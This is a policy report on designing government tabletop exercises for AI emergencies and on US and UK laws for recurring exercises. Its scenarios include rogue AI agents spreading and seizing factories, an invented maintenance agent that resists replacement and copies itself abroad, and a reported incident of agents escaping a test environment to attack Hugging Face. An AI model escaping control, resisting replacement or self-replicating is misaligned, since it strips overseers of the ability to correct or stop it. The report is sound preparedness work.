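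Short, repeated exercises are good for exploring because each group notices different problems. They are worse for testing a plan, since players who haven't read it can only say what they would like it to contain. When an exercise's purpose is badly chosen, the after-action report usually lists findings the organisers could have written beforehand, such as "departments should communicate better". It helps to ask a question that could be answered no, such as whether a duty officer can determine within 15 minutes who is in charge.

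### The scenario

Organisers have to decide whether people or an AI system will cause the crisis. Recent exercises have done both.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which criminals caused the crisis. RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila developed them for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, who played Cabinet members. The criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional model backed by the players' own government, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competing model appeared with equal capabilities, few safety constraints and published weights, so the players could no longer deal with the problem by pressuring one company.

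Misuse was also the subject of a January 2025 exercise that the Center for AI Policy held with emergency responders, federal officials and AI specialists at an operations centre in Fairfax County, Virginia. They discussed how tools already on the market could delay emergency services or shut them down for long periods, according to the organisation's *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* (2025). *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger RAND series, which dealt with misuse of AI to create biological threats and included the accidental release of an AI-generated virus.

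Robot Insurgency, by contrast, is about loss of control. It opens with a cyberattack that takes over vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading worldwide and have begun to seize factories. The simulation in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) started with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI developer. Its organisers then added signs of foreign interference and a possible Chinese breakthrough to AGI.

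RAND has also compared 26 games, held between June 2025 and February 2026, that used five scenarios. Two concerned energy, one in Europe and one on the Korean Peninsula. The other three were called Remote Control, Cyber Surprise, and Business and Civil Society. RAND describes their common subject as a period in which social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control might collapse. That subject is broader than either misuse or loss of control.

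| Exercise | Date | Players | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, first exercise | June 2024 | Over 50 experts | Cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system |
| Center for AI Policy | January 2025 | Emergency responders, officials, AI specialists | Misuse |
| Institute for Security and Technology | April 2025 | Attendees at a Washington symposium | Possible loss of control |
| Smith and colleagues, 4 runs | From spring 2025 | 11 to 14 in each run | Loss of control |
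| RAND, 26 games | June 2025 to February 2026 | Varied with the scenario | Five scenarios on wider disruption |
| Shenk and colleagues, 10 runs | Published April 2026 | 119 in total | Misuse and accidental release of a virus |
| Shamir and colleagues, 3 runs | 2026 | 15 to 20 senior officials in each run | Misuse |

A misuse scenario is easier to write than a loss-of-control scenario and easier for ministers to believe, and it tests much of what a loss-of-control response would need. Shamir and colleagues say that six issues dominated all three sessions, although their summary lists seven. The players debated when a run of attacks becomes a national crisis, how to act against a company the state had publicly funded, and how to judge a risk that only the developer could assess. They also discussed openly published models, protecting infrastructure, cooperating with allies, and how to use the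 crisis to achieve lasting reform. Nearly all of these issues would also come up if an AI system escaped by itself.

A misuse exercise leaves out the problem of an AI system that nobody directs. In the second turn of Robot Insurgency, every group wanted to attack the rogue agents but was unsure how. Ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. The players also asked what the agents were trying to achieve and whether anyone could communicate with them, which police pursuing a criminal group would not need to ask. A government that has held only misuse exercises therefore shouldn't claim to have rehearsed loss of control.

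A scenario can begin as an apparent cyberattack by a person and turn into an incident caused by an AI system. Players who spend the first hour looking for a human intruder will learn how hard it is to change course, and the organisers will see which instructions in the cyber plan no longer make sense.

The severity of a scenario needs as much care as its cause. Many players in Robot Insurgency thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far. That is acceptable in exploratory work, since it leads people to ask what the country should build beforehand. In a test of an existing plan, it wastes the players' time because nothing they do makes a difference. Organisers can tell that a scenario is too severe when players stop discussing what to order now and start discussing what someone should have done five years ago. A scenario can also be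 so mild that the lead department handles it alone and ministers have nothing to decide.

Organisers should usually set the scenario in the near future. Smith and colleagues chose 12 to 18 months ahead and told players to assume that politics and technology had otherwise changed little. The assumption stops players from inventing a helpful new agency or law. For longer-range planning, organisers could use one of the five AI scenarios that the UK's Government Office for Science published in July 2026 as a setting, though they would still have to add an incident. *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Aldane, 2026) reports that the scenarios are meant to make policy more robust.

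A scenario confined to one sector is easier to staff. EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reports that the G7 countries intend to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks in finance, though they had not announced a date as of mid-October. Bank regulators could examine interrupted payments in far more detail than a cabinet could. But they could contribute little about hospitals, and the exercise would not show how sectors would compete for the same few AI specialists.

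### The players

The right players are the people who would do the job in a real emergency, but getting them to take part is harder than it sounds. Current or former government principals and staff filled 17 of the 50 places in the four Robot Insurgency runs, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33. One group of 12 had only one current or former government participant. RAND wanted varied experience because it was looking for ideas, whereas a ministry testing whether its duty officer understands the plan needs that officer to play.

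Asking officials to play ministers, as in the three European exercises, is a reasonable compromise. Officials are easier to book, know how government works, and may speak more freely than ministers, who have reputations to protect. However, the exercise shows only what officials think ministers would do. If the hardest decision is whether to disconnect 30 hospitals, the minister accountable for it should face it in at least one exercise.

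The more people take part in an exercise, the less each can contribute. If CISA's 50 experts had held one conversation for the whole four hours, each could have spoken for less than five minutes on average. Thirteen people in a two-hour RAND exercise could each have spoken for about nine minutes. A large group, preferably split between rooms, suits a test of how information passes among many organisations, but an exercise about a decision by ministers needs a smaller group.

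Some players can represent parties with different interests. In the Institute for Security and Technology's simulation, participants played the Central Intelligence Agency, the State Department and China, among others. If one player has to argue as a foreign government or a hospital manager would, the others will find it harder to assume that everyone will cooperate. Air Force Times' *How wargaming can help us prepare for modern crises* recommends matrix games, in which several parties make decisions as the scenario develops, for conflicts between such parties.

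Organizers can easily tell when an exercise has the wrong participants, because players say "somebody from health would know that" or a deputy promises to take the matter back to the office.

### Whether AI developers should take part

The main argument for including developers is that they know things no one else does. In the European exercises, the government had no independent way to assess the model and depended on what the company chose to disclose. Participants in Robot Insurgency similarly noted that most of the expertise is in private companies. A facilitator who plays the company instead will tend to make it respond quickly and helpfully.

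Organisers may also want to keep developers out of some discussions. Officials may not want to admit in front of a company that they cannot tell whether it is lying. A company that hears ministers debate when they would order a shutdown learns how much it could resist. If several developers attend, each may be reluctant to describe its weaknesses to competitors. CISA invited OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Scale AI to its first exercise, which was sensible because that exercise was about sharing information. The case for excluding developers is stronger when ministers might have to overrule a company.

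Companies also hold their own exercises. In October 2026 Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers were privately working through scenarios for a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, power or water. OpenAI told Axios that it holds preparedness exercises and doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025) had noted "incident readiness exercises" in Anthropic's safety policy. The company rewrote that policy in February 2026.

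Accounts of the Axios report differ in emphasis. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* presents the planning as preparation for a runaway AI, while NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* stresses the public and political reaction. The report itself, republished by Ya Libnan as *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), supports the second reading. It describes a search for worst-case scenarios but says the planning "focuses mainly on racing to educate members of Congress". The companies also want to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster.

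It is legitimate for a company to rehearse this, but doing so gives a government little reassurance about containment. Officials could ask each major developer what its last exercise tested, who took part and whether anyone tried to contact a public authority. They could also test specific company procedures in a joint exercise. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI's responders must pause an agent's activity if they do not identify an alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its models breached Hugging Face. Officials could use a joint exercise to find out whether such an alert would have reached anyone in government during that day.

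The best arrangement is to include developers but keep their engineers in a separate room. The engineers can answer questions by telephone, as they would in a real crisis, while ministers discuss compulsory measures in private. Organisers should then repeat the exercise with an independent specialist playing a developer who is unreachable or disputes the danger, to test whether the plan works without the company's cooperation.

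### What the players know, and when

Robot Insurgency did not tell players that AI agents were behind the attack until the second turn, and this produced its most useful finding. Players wanted to prepare for aggression around Taiwan if they suspected China, but wanted China's help if they suspected terrorists or a rogue AI. They recognised that the government could not easily do both, so a wrong guess in the first days could have ruined the right response later. They also found measures that made sense whatever the cause, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres.

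Organisers can make the uncertainty realistic by giving players conflicting reports. For example, an engineer might blame the AI agent, a manager might blame a hacker, and an intelligence official might have moderate confidence in a third explanation. The players then have to decide how much evidence they need before acting, which is also the main difficulty with triggers in an AI incident plan. The organisers should write down in advance what a careful reader could conclude from the reports, so that they don't mistake correct guesses for good reasoning.

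Helping the players too much hides weaknesses. In the RAND exercises, an expert briefed the group and answered questions, and the players discussed courses of action that their fictional staff had prepared. This help is necessary if players arrive unprepared and have two hours. In a test of a real plan, players should have to find their own adviser and draft their own options. If they are given the options, the exercise doesn't show whether anyone in the ministry could have drafted them.

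Each inject should force a decision. If the players would do the same things without it, the organisers can drop it, however dramatic it is. Small practical obstacles often work better than spectacular ones. Betsy Soehren Jones, who runs exercises for energy companies, told Hurley that her injects include a chief information officer who gets stuck in a lift.

Most injects follow a script, which makes it possible to compare two groups but also allows players to wait passively for the next inject. The alternative is an opponent who reacts. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a November 2025 wargame about an Arctic crisis in which an off-the-shelf AI system played Russia against defence attachés from NATO countries. The organisers were testing whether the system could simulate a state credibly. An AI system could play an escaped agent in much the same way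 and respond to each containment measure, but two groups would then face different events and their times would be harder to compare. A good compromise is to fix the main injects and let a human controller choose between prepared consequences.

The organisers must also prevent anyone from mistaking the exercise for reality. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* reports that on 9 November 1979 a recorded missile-attack scenario was mistakenly sent outside the headquarters of North American air defence. Built-in checks exposed the error in less than six minutes, but fighter aircraft had already taken off. In an AI exercise, the dangerous material would include fake shutdown orders and imitations of a minister's voice. Every message should carry an exercise label at the beginning and end, even when a player copies it into a summary. Players should use telephone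 numbers and email accounts that the organisers have set aside for the day.

### Measures of success

Organisers should set the measures before the exercise, because afterwards people tend to remember whatever went well. A white paper that Hurley cites suggests measuring response time and proper escalation. Times are easy to compare between exercises, but a team can score well on them with a quick wrong answer, so organisers should pair each one with a check on quality. For example, they should record both how many minutes it took to issue a public statement and whether the statement claimed a cause that nobody had confirmed.

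Officials in the European exercises had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. Organisers could measure this delay by timing how long players take to agree that they have a crisis. If players take 50 minutes this year and 15 minutes next year, after a threshold has been adopted and in a scenario of similar difficulty, the threshold has probably helped.

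RAND used a different method, which suits its exploratory aim. A dedicated notetaker recorded the problems, capabilities and plans that players mentioned and those that the discussion only implied. RAND analysts then compared the notes from the four runs. This method can pick up a need that nobody stated, but it gives the notetaker a lot of influence, since two people may disagree about what a conversation implied. Having two notetakers work separately and compare their lists only at the end would reduce this problem.

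A score for how satisfied the participants were is the weakest measure. People enjoy a well-run crisis, especially if they win.

### What to publish

Keeping an exercise secret allows officials to admit mistakes and hides real weaknesses from attackers, but publishing its details lets other governments learn from it and helps the public judge whether it was serious. Organisers can usually publish the design and the general lessons while keeping names and specific vulnerabilities private.

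After its first exercise, CISA did not disclose the simulated incident. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) described this as standard practice. The press release, issued the next day, quoted people from ten companies on the value of working together but came too early to contain findings. CISA later published the scenario and the objectives. This order is sensible because a scenario is most useful to organisers before future players have read it, and publishing it once the organisers have finished with it lets others use it.

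Smith and colleagues published more detail, including the scenario, the mix of players in each run and the points on which groups disagreed, without saying who held which view. For example, both groups that discussed public messaging failed to agree on what civilians should do. Some players wanted people to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. A report that listed only points of agreement would have omitted this question, which some government may have to decide.

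A two-page public summary of a ministerial exercise could give the date, the type of scenario, the organisations that took part, the functions tested and the number of faults found. If the summary reports no faults, outsiders can reasonably suspect that the exercise was too easy.

### An illustrative one-day exercise

The following exercise is invented and uses the illustrative risk-register scenario, in which a cloud company's AI agent maintains software for hospitals, a payments firm and a water company, then begins to resist replacement. It is designed to test whether the British government could identify a loss of control, take charge and make a lawful decision about disconnection.

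The exercise has 16 players: five ministers, eight officials, a government lawyer, a manager from a cloud company and an engineer from an AI developer. The last two sit in another room, where the others can reach them only by telephone. The ministers also start elsewhere, with their ordinary paperwork, and join when the officials decide to call them. If nobody has called them by 10:30, the facilitator brings them in and the observers record a failure.

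| Exercise clock | Scenario time | Inject | Decision it forces | What observers record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:30 | Friday, 16:30 | The cloud company rings the science department. For six days somebody has been altering its monitoring records. It suspects a human intruder. | Who leads, and at what level of response | Minutes to name a lead (target: 15) |
| 09:55 | Friday, 16:55 | Two hospitals lose access to patient records. A journalist rings the health department. | Whether to call ministers, and what to say publicly | Minutes to call ministers (target: 20); any unconfirmed claim about the cause |
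| 10:30 | Saturday, 07:00 | A company engineer says the maintenance agent made the changes and has blocked two attempts to replace it. Her manager still blames an intruder. | Whether to act on a suspicion of loss of control | Minutes to reach the agent's developer (target: 30); whether anyone asks what evidence would settle the dispute |
| 11:15 | Saturday, 11:00 | The company offers to slow the agent down. It will disconnect its customers, including 30 hospitals, only if it receives a lawful order. | Whether to slow the agent, disconnect customers or wait | Minutes to identify the legal power and who must sign (target: 30); whether anyone asks which hospitals can work by hand |
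| 12:00 | Saturday, 14:00 | The company receives a call in a minister's voice that reverses the ministers' last decision. | How to prove which instruction is genuine | Whether the company obeys the caller; whether players have a check that doesn't use the network |
| 13:30 | Sunday, 09:00 | The lead official has gone home exhausted. Copies of the agent appear on rented servers in two other countries. | Who takes over, whom to ring abroad and what to request | Minutes to reach a named contact in each country (target: 45); facts lost in the handover |
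| 14:15 | Two weeks later | The agent falls silent. The payments firm asks to reconnect. | Whether to end the response | Whether anyone demands independent evidence that the systems are clean |

The exercise stops for lunch at 12:45 and play ends at 15:00. Scenario time runs at normal speed while the players work on an inject and jumps forward only between some injects, because measurements in minutes would be meaningless if an hour of discussion represented a day.

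Each measure needs an exact definition. The clock for naming a lead starts when the duty officer answers the first call and stops when the science department and the Cabinet Office, asked separately, name the same lead. If the science department names itself after eight minutes and the Cabinet Office names the National Cyber Security Centre, the clock keeps running. The 15-minute target is an assumption, but OpenAI's 30-minute limit gives a rough idea of scale. If a government takes 50 minutes to choose a lead, a developer could pause its agent, or decide not to, before anyone is responsible for responding.

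The day centres on the 11:15 inject, and none of the choices should be a trick. If ministers disconnect the customers, the controller reports postponed operations and a patient's death at a hospital that had no paper records. If they wait, three more hospitals lose their systems. If they slow the agent down, the damage grows more slowly but the agent has time to make more copies. The lawyer has to name the legal power that permits each step.

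To keep the fake noon call from spreading outside the exercise, an organiser reads it aloud from a labelled script instead of playing a convincing recording. The manager in the other room then decides whether to comply, using only what the players have told the company about how to verify an order.

From 15:00 to 16:30 the players review the day. Each player first writes down, alone, the decision they would change and the information they lacked. They then talk, starting with the most junior person, because officials are less likely to mention a minister's mistake once the minister has described the day as a success. The observers read out the times last. Their notes go into the after-action report.

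If five ministers are not available for a whole day, a shorter version could end at lunch and still test the lead, the escalation, the legal order and the fake call. It would leave out international contacts and the decision to stand down, which a second morning could cover.

### What an exercise cannot show

An exercise does not show how likely its scenario is. Robot Insurgency begins with 26 deaths, a number chosen for the scenario, which all four groups of players accepted as part of the rules. Participants may remember the scenario vividly and treat that memory as evidence that it is likely. Organisers can reduce this risk by stating the risk-register estimate, with its uncertainty, at the start and again in the final report.

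A tabletop exercise also cannot show how a real AI system would behave. In the invented exercise, the agent copies itself on Sunday morning because the scenario writers scheduled it then. A real agent might do so on the first day, or might lack the ability. Letting an AI system play the agent would make the opponent less predictable, but it would mainly show how a model portrays an escaped AI when asked to. Evidence about real behaviour has to come from technical evaluations and past incidents, and scenario writers should revise their timetables when either provides new evidence.

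The results also depend on the choices of whoever wrote the scenario. The European players found that openly published models are harder to control, but the writers had introduced such a model in the second turn to remove the players' leverage. The players in Robot Insurgency wanted better ways to shut down robots and other connected machines, as one would expect after a scenario in which such machines kill people. These findings may well be right, but four groups that reach the same conclusion from the same briefing don't provide four independent pieces of evidence for it.

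As a partial remedy, RAND plans to give some players in future runs a capability that earlier groups lacked, such as rapid attribution of the cyberattack, and see whether it changes the outcome. With so few runs, the players' different backgrounds could still explain the result, so the organisers would need to repeat the exercise with and without the capability, using similar groups. A government could also ask a second team to write a scenario from different assumptions, for instance that the developer detects the problem early and the danger comes from officials who overreact. If the same fault appears in both exercises, it is more likely to come from the emergency plan than from the scenario.

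## Making the exercises regular and acting on their findings

If a government takes 50 minutes to name a lead agency during a one-day AI exercise, it can find out whether it has improved only by running a similar exercise again. The second exercise is harder to arrange because by then the minister may have changed and the organisers may have returned to their ordinary jobs. Governments have used laws, fixed dates and public commitments to keep other exercises going for decades, but they have been much less reliable at fixing the problems those exercises revealed.

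Neither the United States nor Britain appears to have a recurring national exercise for AI emergencies. A 2022 American law could lead to at least one.

### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022

Congress passed the Act in December 2022 to make the federal government assess and prepare for disasters large enough to set back or end human civilisation. Its definitions in the U.S. Code, the compiled federal statutes, list pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies". Though they do not name AI, the word "accidental" is enough to cover loss of control. Senators had AI in mind when they considered the bill, but the example in *Senate Report 117-254* is of AI "being abused", which is misuse rather than loss of control.

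The Act creates four duties, each of which leads to the next.

| Duty | Who must do it | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years and report to Congress | Homeland security secretary, with the head of FEMA | 23 December 2023, then every 10 years | Assessment published in October 2024 |
| Add an annex on protecting civilians in a catastrophe to each federal interagency operational plan | Homeland security secretary, with the head of FEMA | None | Unclear |
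| Hold an exercise to test the strategy in the annex | Head of FEMA | One year after the annex | Unclear |
| Send Congress an after-action report | Homeland security secretary, with the head of FEMA | One year after the exercise | Unclear |

The government carried out the assessment, though probably late. The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA commissioned it from a research centre that RAND runs for the department, and RAND (2024) examined AI alongside five other threats. RAND's newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) announced the results on 31 October 2024, ten months after the deadline for reporting to Congress, though the department may have sent Congress a version sooner.

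The next report is not due until December 2033. A ten-year interval is too long for AI, though it suits supervolcanoes, whose danger hardly changes from one decade to the next. The 2024 assessment came out less than two years before OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, and Congress could wait another seven years for an update that covers such incidents.

The annex would be useful in an AI emergency because the U.S. Code requires its planners to make pessimistic assumptions. They must assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments are largely unable to work, and that the armed forces can offer little help. The affected sectors may include transport, communications, energy, health care and water. A government that had cut power and networks to contain an AI system might face much the same conditions. The planners must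 also specify which legal authorities the government would use and how it would get help from allies.

However, the annex covers feeding and protecting people. The Act does not require a plan to find an AI system, isolate it or deal with its developer, so an exercise based on the annex could meet the legal requirement without rehearsing any of these steps.

A more basic flaw is that the annex has no deadline. The exercise is due within a year of the annex, so a department that never finishes the annex never has to hold the exercise. If officials completed the annex on 1 June 2027, they would have until June 2028 to hold the exercise and until June 2029 to report on it, more than six years after Congress passed the Act. No public record of the annex or the exercise is readily available. Either may still exist, since agencies keep some plans confidential, and members of Congress could write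 to FEMA to find out.

The Act also requires only one exercise. Congress could create a regular programme by setting a deadline for the annex, requiring a new exercise every two or three years, and specifying that at least some exercises must involve an AI system outside anyone's control.

### How American national exercises became regular

The U.S. Code already requires FEMA to hold national exercises for other emergencies at least every two years. These exercises test how governments at all levels would prevent terrorist attacks and respond to catastrophes.

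That rule took nearly two decades to develop. The Congressional Research Service briefing *National Level Exercises* (2026) traces it to a 1988 order by President Reagan that set up an exercise programme but did not require exercises of national scope. In 1998 a Senate committee complained that few top officials had ever fully taken part in an exercise and asked for one that would involve them. Four large exercises on terrorist attacks followed between 2000 and 2007. In 2006, after Hurricane Katrina had shown how badly prepared the government was, Congress passed a law requiring an exercise at least every two years. It also widened participation from top federal officials to state and local governments and others.

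The legal duty to hold regular exercises has outlasted several presidents and changes of name, so setting a fixed interval in law seems to work. But the law cannot guarantee that staff will be available. For example, FEMA cancelled most of the 2020 cybersecurity exercise because it was busy with Covid-19.

Since 2014 the exercises have covered earthquakes, hurricanes, international threats and cyberattacks. The Congressional Research Service does not describe any of them as an AI emergency. The current exercise began in April 2026 and will end in 2027. Its players, including the state of Colorado and the trade association for private electricity companies, deal with damage to infrastructure after cyberattacks enabled by a transnational terrorist organisation. Organisers could still use the later stages to rehearse part of an AI emergency, for example by telling players that the police have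 arrested the terrorists but the AI agents they used are still attacking.

FEMA runs the exercises but does not choose their subjects alone. The Principals Committee of the National Security Council, a group of the president's most senior security advisers, sets priorities that often guide the design. Anyone who wants a national exercise on AI loss of control should therefore try to persuade the White House, or ask Congress to write the subject into law. Existing law covers "catastrophic incidents" in general, so FEMA could hold such an exercise without a change in the law.

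The Congressional Research Service says that exercises alternate between adversaries and natural disasters, although those in 2022 and 2024 both centred on natural disasters. If the alternation resumes, the 2028 exercise will be about a natural disaster, and an exercise about AI would have to wait until 2030. Adding an AI failure to the 2028 scenario would be quicker. The 2024 exercise is a precedent, since it was about a hurricane in Hawaii but included cyberattacks in Guam that made supply problems worse.

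### Who keeps track of the lessons

FEMA's guidance calls for every exercise to produce lessons, corrective actions and an improvement plan. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reported in May 2020 that FEMA had no formal way to record and track these results. The Department of Homeland Security agreed and set up two systems for prioritizing after-action reports and setting deadlines to finish them. The Congressional Research Service still suggests that Congress check whether agencies act on the findings. Outsiders cannot check for themselves because FEMA does not publish the results of its national exercises.

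In June 2026, FEMA (2026) invited comments on its plan to keep collecting after-action reports and improvement plans, which it uses to assess the country's capabilities and support later exercises. A central collection is a sensible start, but it records what people intend to do, so somebody still has to check a year later whether they did it.

Agencies can also fail to share lessons with each other. The energy and health departments hold large exercises, and no rule requires them to coordinate them with FEMA's or combine the findings. This would be a serious problem for AI, because the same fault could appear in several sectors. If an electricity company found in one exercise that it could not reach its AI supplier at night, a hospital group using the same supplier would need to know.

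A second law offers a better model for AI than the general duty to hold national exercises. The U.S. Code's *National Cyber Exercise Program* establishes a standing programme at CISA to test the national plan for cyber incidents. The exercises must reflect current risk assessments and, as far as practicable, simulate the partial or complete failure of a government or infrastructure network. CISA must design them to produce prompt after-action reports and to let agencies quickly apply the lessons to their work. It must also offer model exercises that other governments and companies can adapt.

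CISA could probably run an exercise on an AI agent's cyberattack under this law as it stands. To make such exercises compulsory, Congress would need to add only one sentence, requiring some of CISA's exercises to simulate an AI system that its operator cannot control. The model exercises could be especially valuable, since a county hospital is unlikely to have anyone who can write a plausible scenario about an AI agent.

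### Cygnus, PEGASUS and the Covid-19 Inquiry

Britain's pandemic planning is an example of a good exercise with poor follow-up. In October 2016 the government spent three days rehearsing an influenza pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus. Its report warned that the country's plans and capacity would not be enough in a severe pandemic. Officials had not finished acting on the lessons when Covid-19 arrived, and the government did not publish the report until October 2020.

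Cygnus found serious weaknesses more than three years before they mattered, but the follow-up work failed, having had to compete with everything else the government was doing. In a June 2026 Commons debate (Hansard, *Preparedness for National Emergencies*, 2026), a former shadow minister said that the previous government had been distracted by Brexit. That is an opponent's judgement, but any government that plans AI exercises should expect some other crisis to need the same staff. Better follow-up would not have solved everything, since Cygnus had rehearsed influenza and the country faced a coronavirus.

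The UK's independent public inquiry into Covid-19 recommended that the country's four governments hold a joint pandemic exercise at least every three years. It also called for a public report within three months of any civil emergency exercise and, within six months, an action plan setting out who will do what.

In a June 2025 update on its response to the Inquiry, the UK government described a proposed National Exercising Programme with one "Tier 1" exercise every year from 2026 to 2030. Tier 1 exercises are the largest kind and involve the devolved governments, local responders, businesses and voluntary groups. The government promised to publish the findings of each one unless it has a good reason not to, such as national security. But it said this could take up to 12 months, while the Inquiry wanted the findings published within three.

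The PEGASUS pandemic exercise illustrates the longer limit. It ran from September to November 2025, and its full report is due in winter 2026, by which time the next annual exercise should already have taken place. Officials could use the early findings in the meantime, but hospitals, companies and outside researchers would not have seen them. The same delay would do more harm after an AI exercise, because the companies involved might replace their systems before the report came out. A government could publish a short list of faults and corrections within three months and take longer over the full account.

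It isn't clear whether the annual programme has started on time. In a July 2026 progress report, the Cabinet Office looked back at PEGASUS and promised a home defence exercise in 2027, but named no national exercise for 2026.

Another British commitment shows how easily deadlines slip. In June 2025 the government said it would publish a document setting out what it expects of lead departments by the end of that year. According to the Conservative MP Mike Wood in the June 2026 debate, ministers later promised it for spring 2026. In July the Cabinet Office said it would appear in the autumn. Each new date looked reasonable by itself, so anyone who tracks corrections from an AI exercise should keep the original deadline next to the current one to show the full delay.

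### Outside scrutiny and the 2027 home defence exercise

Officials have reason to be generous when they assess their own work, so the Cabinet Office has promised panels of outside experts. The panels will examine how well the government has prepared for "whole-system" crises, which affect most of society at once, and recommend improvements. The Cabinet Office ran a pilot in December 2025 with the UK Resilience Academy, the government's training body for emergency planners, but had not launched the full programme by July 2026.

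The government's examples of whole-system risks are pandemics and national power cuts. The Cabinet Office does not mention AI in its description of the panels or of the home defence exercise. The exercise will involve everyone from local responders to ministers, so it would be a good opportunity to test an AI incident plan.

AI is most likely to enter either programme through the classified National Security Risk Assessment, which the panels will use to plan their work. Under the government's 2025 update, if a risk in the assessment changes, for instance because its likely impact rises substantially, officials will identify it as a priority for an exercise. That rule would not cover a loss-of-control scenario that stayed in a departmental register. This is a strong practical reason to move the scenario into the national assessment, where a worrying test result could raise its score and then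 lead to an exercise.

Britain has also begun to use red teams, groups that look for flaws in other people's plans. In 2026 the Government Office for Science helped a red team challenge the government's internal assessment of its 23 response capabilities. The government says it is now dealing with the findings. A similar team could examine the AI incident plan before ministers rehearse it, so that they don't spend a day on faults a careful reader could have found.

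Parliament has shown some interest in AI emergencies, though it has had little information about exercises. In the June 2026 debate Alex Sobel, the MP who drafted the shutdown amendment, argued that the UK would be helpless in an AI emergency. James Frith, the minister who replied, said that exercises in general were essential. On AI he spoke about secure access to the technology and a new government unit for supporting it, but mentioned no AI exercise. Outside experts with the necessary security clearance would be better placed than MPs to ask which AI scenario the government had rehearsed and which faults remained unfixed.

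### Which governments have a recurring AI exercise

The table compares the main American and British arrangements. None of them requires an exercise on loss of control.

| Exercise | What keeps it going | Interval | What the government publishes | AI loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national exercises | A legal duty | At least every two years | No results | Not in any exercise listed since 2014 |
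| Exercise under the 2022 Act | A legal duty that begins with the annex | Once | Not specified; Congress receives a report | Possible but not required |
| UK Tier 1 exercises | A proposed government programme | Yearly, 2026 to 2030 | Findings within 12 months, with exceptions | None announced |
| UK home defence exercise | A government commitment | Once, in 2027 | Not stated | None announced |

CISA's two AI tabletop exercises come closest to a series, but they covered cyber incidents involving AI systems, and CISA has not announced a regular schedule for more. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises, which Smith and colleagues ran four times, dealt with rogue AI agents, but they were research, and no government is obliged to repeat them.

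There is less evidence about other governments. Policy researchers have asked Australia's emergency management agency to add AI to its exercises and have recommended that China hold regular tabletop exercises. These requests suggest that neither country had a recurring AI exercise at the time, but only official schedules could confirm it. The schedules of the European Union and Singapore also need to be checked. An exercise's title doesn't reliably show what it covers, because one called "AI security" may be about hackers who steal data from a chatbot. It is more useful to ask who is responsible for the exercise, when the next two will take place, whether the scenario includes a system that resists its operators, and what has changed since the last one.

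### The proposed investigations board

Real incidents can teach governments things that no scenario writer would think of, if someone finds out what happened. The ROOT CAUSE Act, introduced by Republican congressman Morgan Luttrell and co-sponsored by Democrat Ritchie Torres, would place a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within CISA. According to ExecutiveGov, the board would investigate the causes of major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI, and recommend ways to prevent a repeat.

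The board could not regulate companies or enforce rules, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability because of its findings. Air accident investigators work in a similar way, on the theory that people speak more openly when the investigator is not trying to punish them. Such openness could matter a great deal for AI, because the developer usually holds the logs. But a company or agency could ignore the board's recommendations. Congress could reduce this problem by having the board report, a year after each investigation, which recommendations each organisation had adopted.

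Board members would have to approve each investigation by majority vote, using published criteria, and Congress would regularly oversee the board. These safeguards would make it harder to use the board against a political enemy, but they could delay the start of an investigation. Agencies would need a separate duty to preserve logs in the meantime.

The board's focus on cyber incidents could also exclude some cases of loss of control. The attack on Hugging Face would probably qualify if the board considered it major, because AI agents broke into a company's systems. But the board might not review an incident in which an AI agent damaged a hospital's records using access its operator had given it. Congress could have the board cover serious incidents in which an AI system acts outside its operator's control, even without a break-in.

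An investigation would help exercise planners most by producing an accurate timeline. For example, they could give players the information that real officials had at each stage of the Hugging Face incident and see whether the players identified the attacker sooner than OpenAI did. The results would also help the board, since a recommendation that makes no difference in an exercise may need more work.

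House Republicans introduced three other bills with this one, according to ExecutiveGov. One of these, the AI INSIGHT Act, would have CISA help federal agencies see which AI agents are on their networks, limit what each agent can access, and shut it off if necessary. If Congress passed the bill, each agency could test the shutdown on a real but harmless agent and record how long it took.

### Whether exercises improve real responses

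It is hard to prove that exercises work. Catastrophes are rare and differ from one another, and nobody can run the same one twice to compare a government that has rehearsed with one that hasn't. Participants may feel more confident afterwards, but that doesn't show they would perform better in a real emergency.

Individual cases give mixed evidence on whether exercises help. A Senate report found the US government largely unprepared for Hurricane Katrina, even though officials had already held two of the large terrorism exercises. Those exercises had rehearsed attacks with weapons of mass destruction, so they were poor preparation for a flood. By contrast, the British prime minister credited a well-rehearsed plan for the response to the 2026 hack of the Department for Work and Pensions. Neither case shows how the same officials would have done without the exercises.

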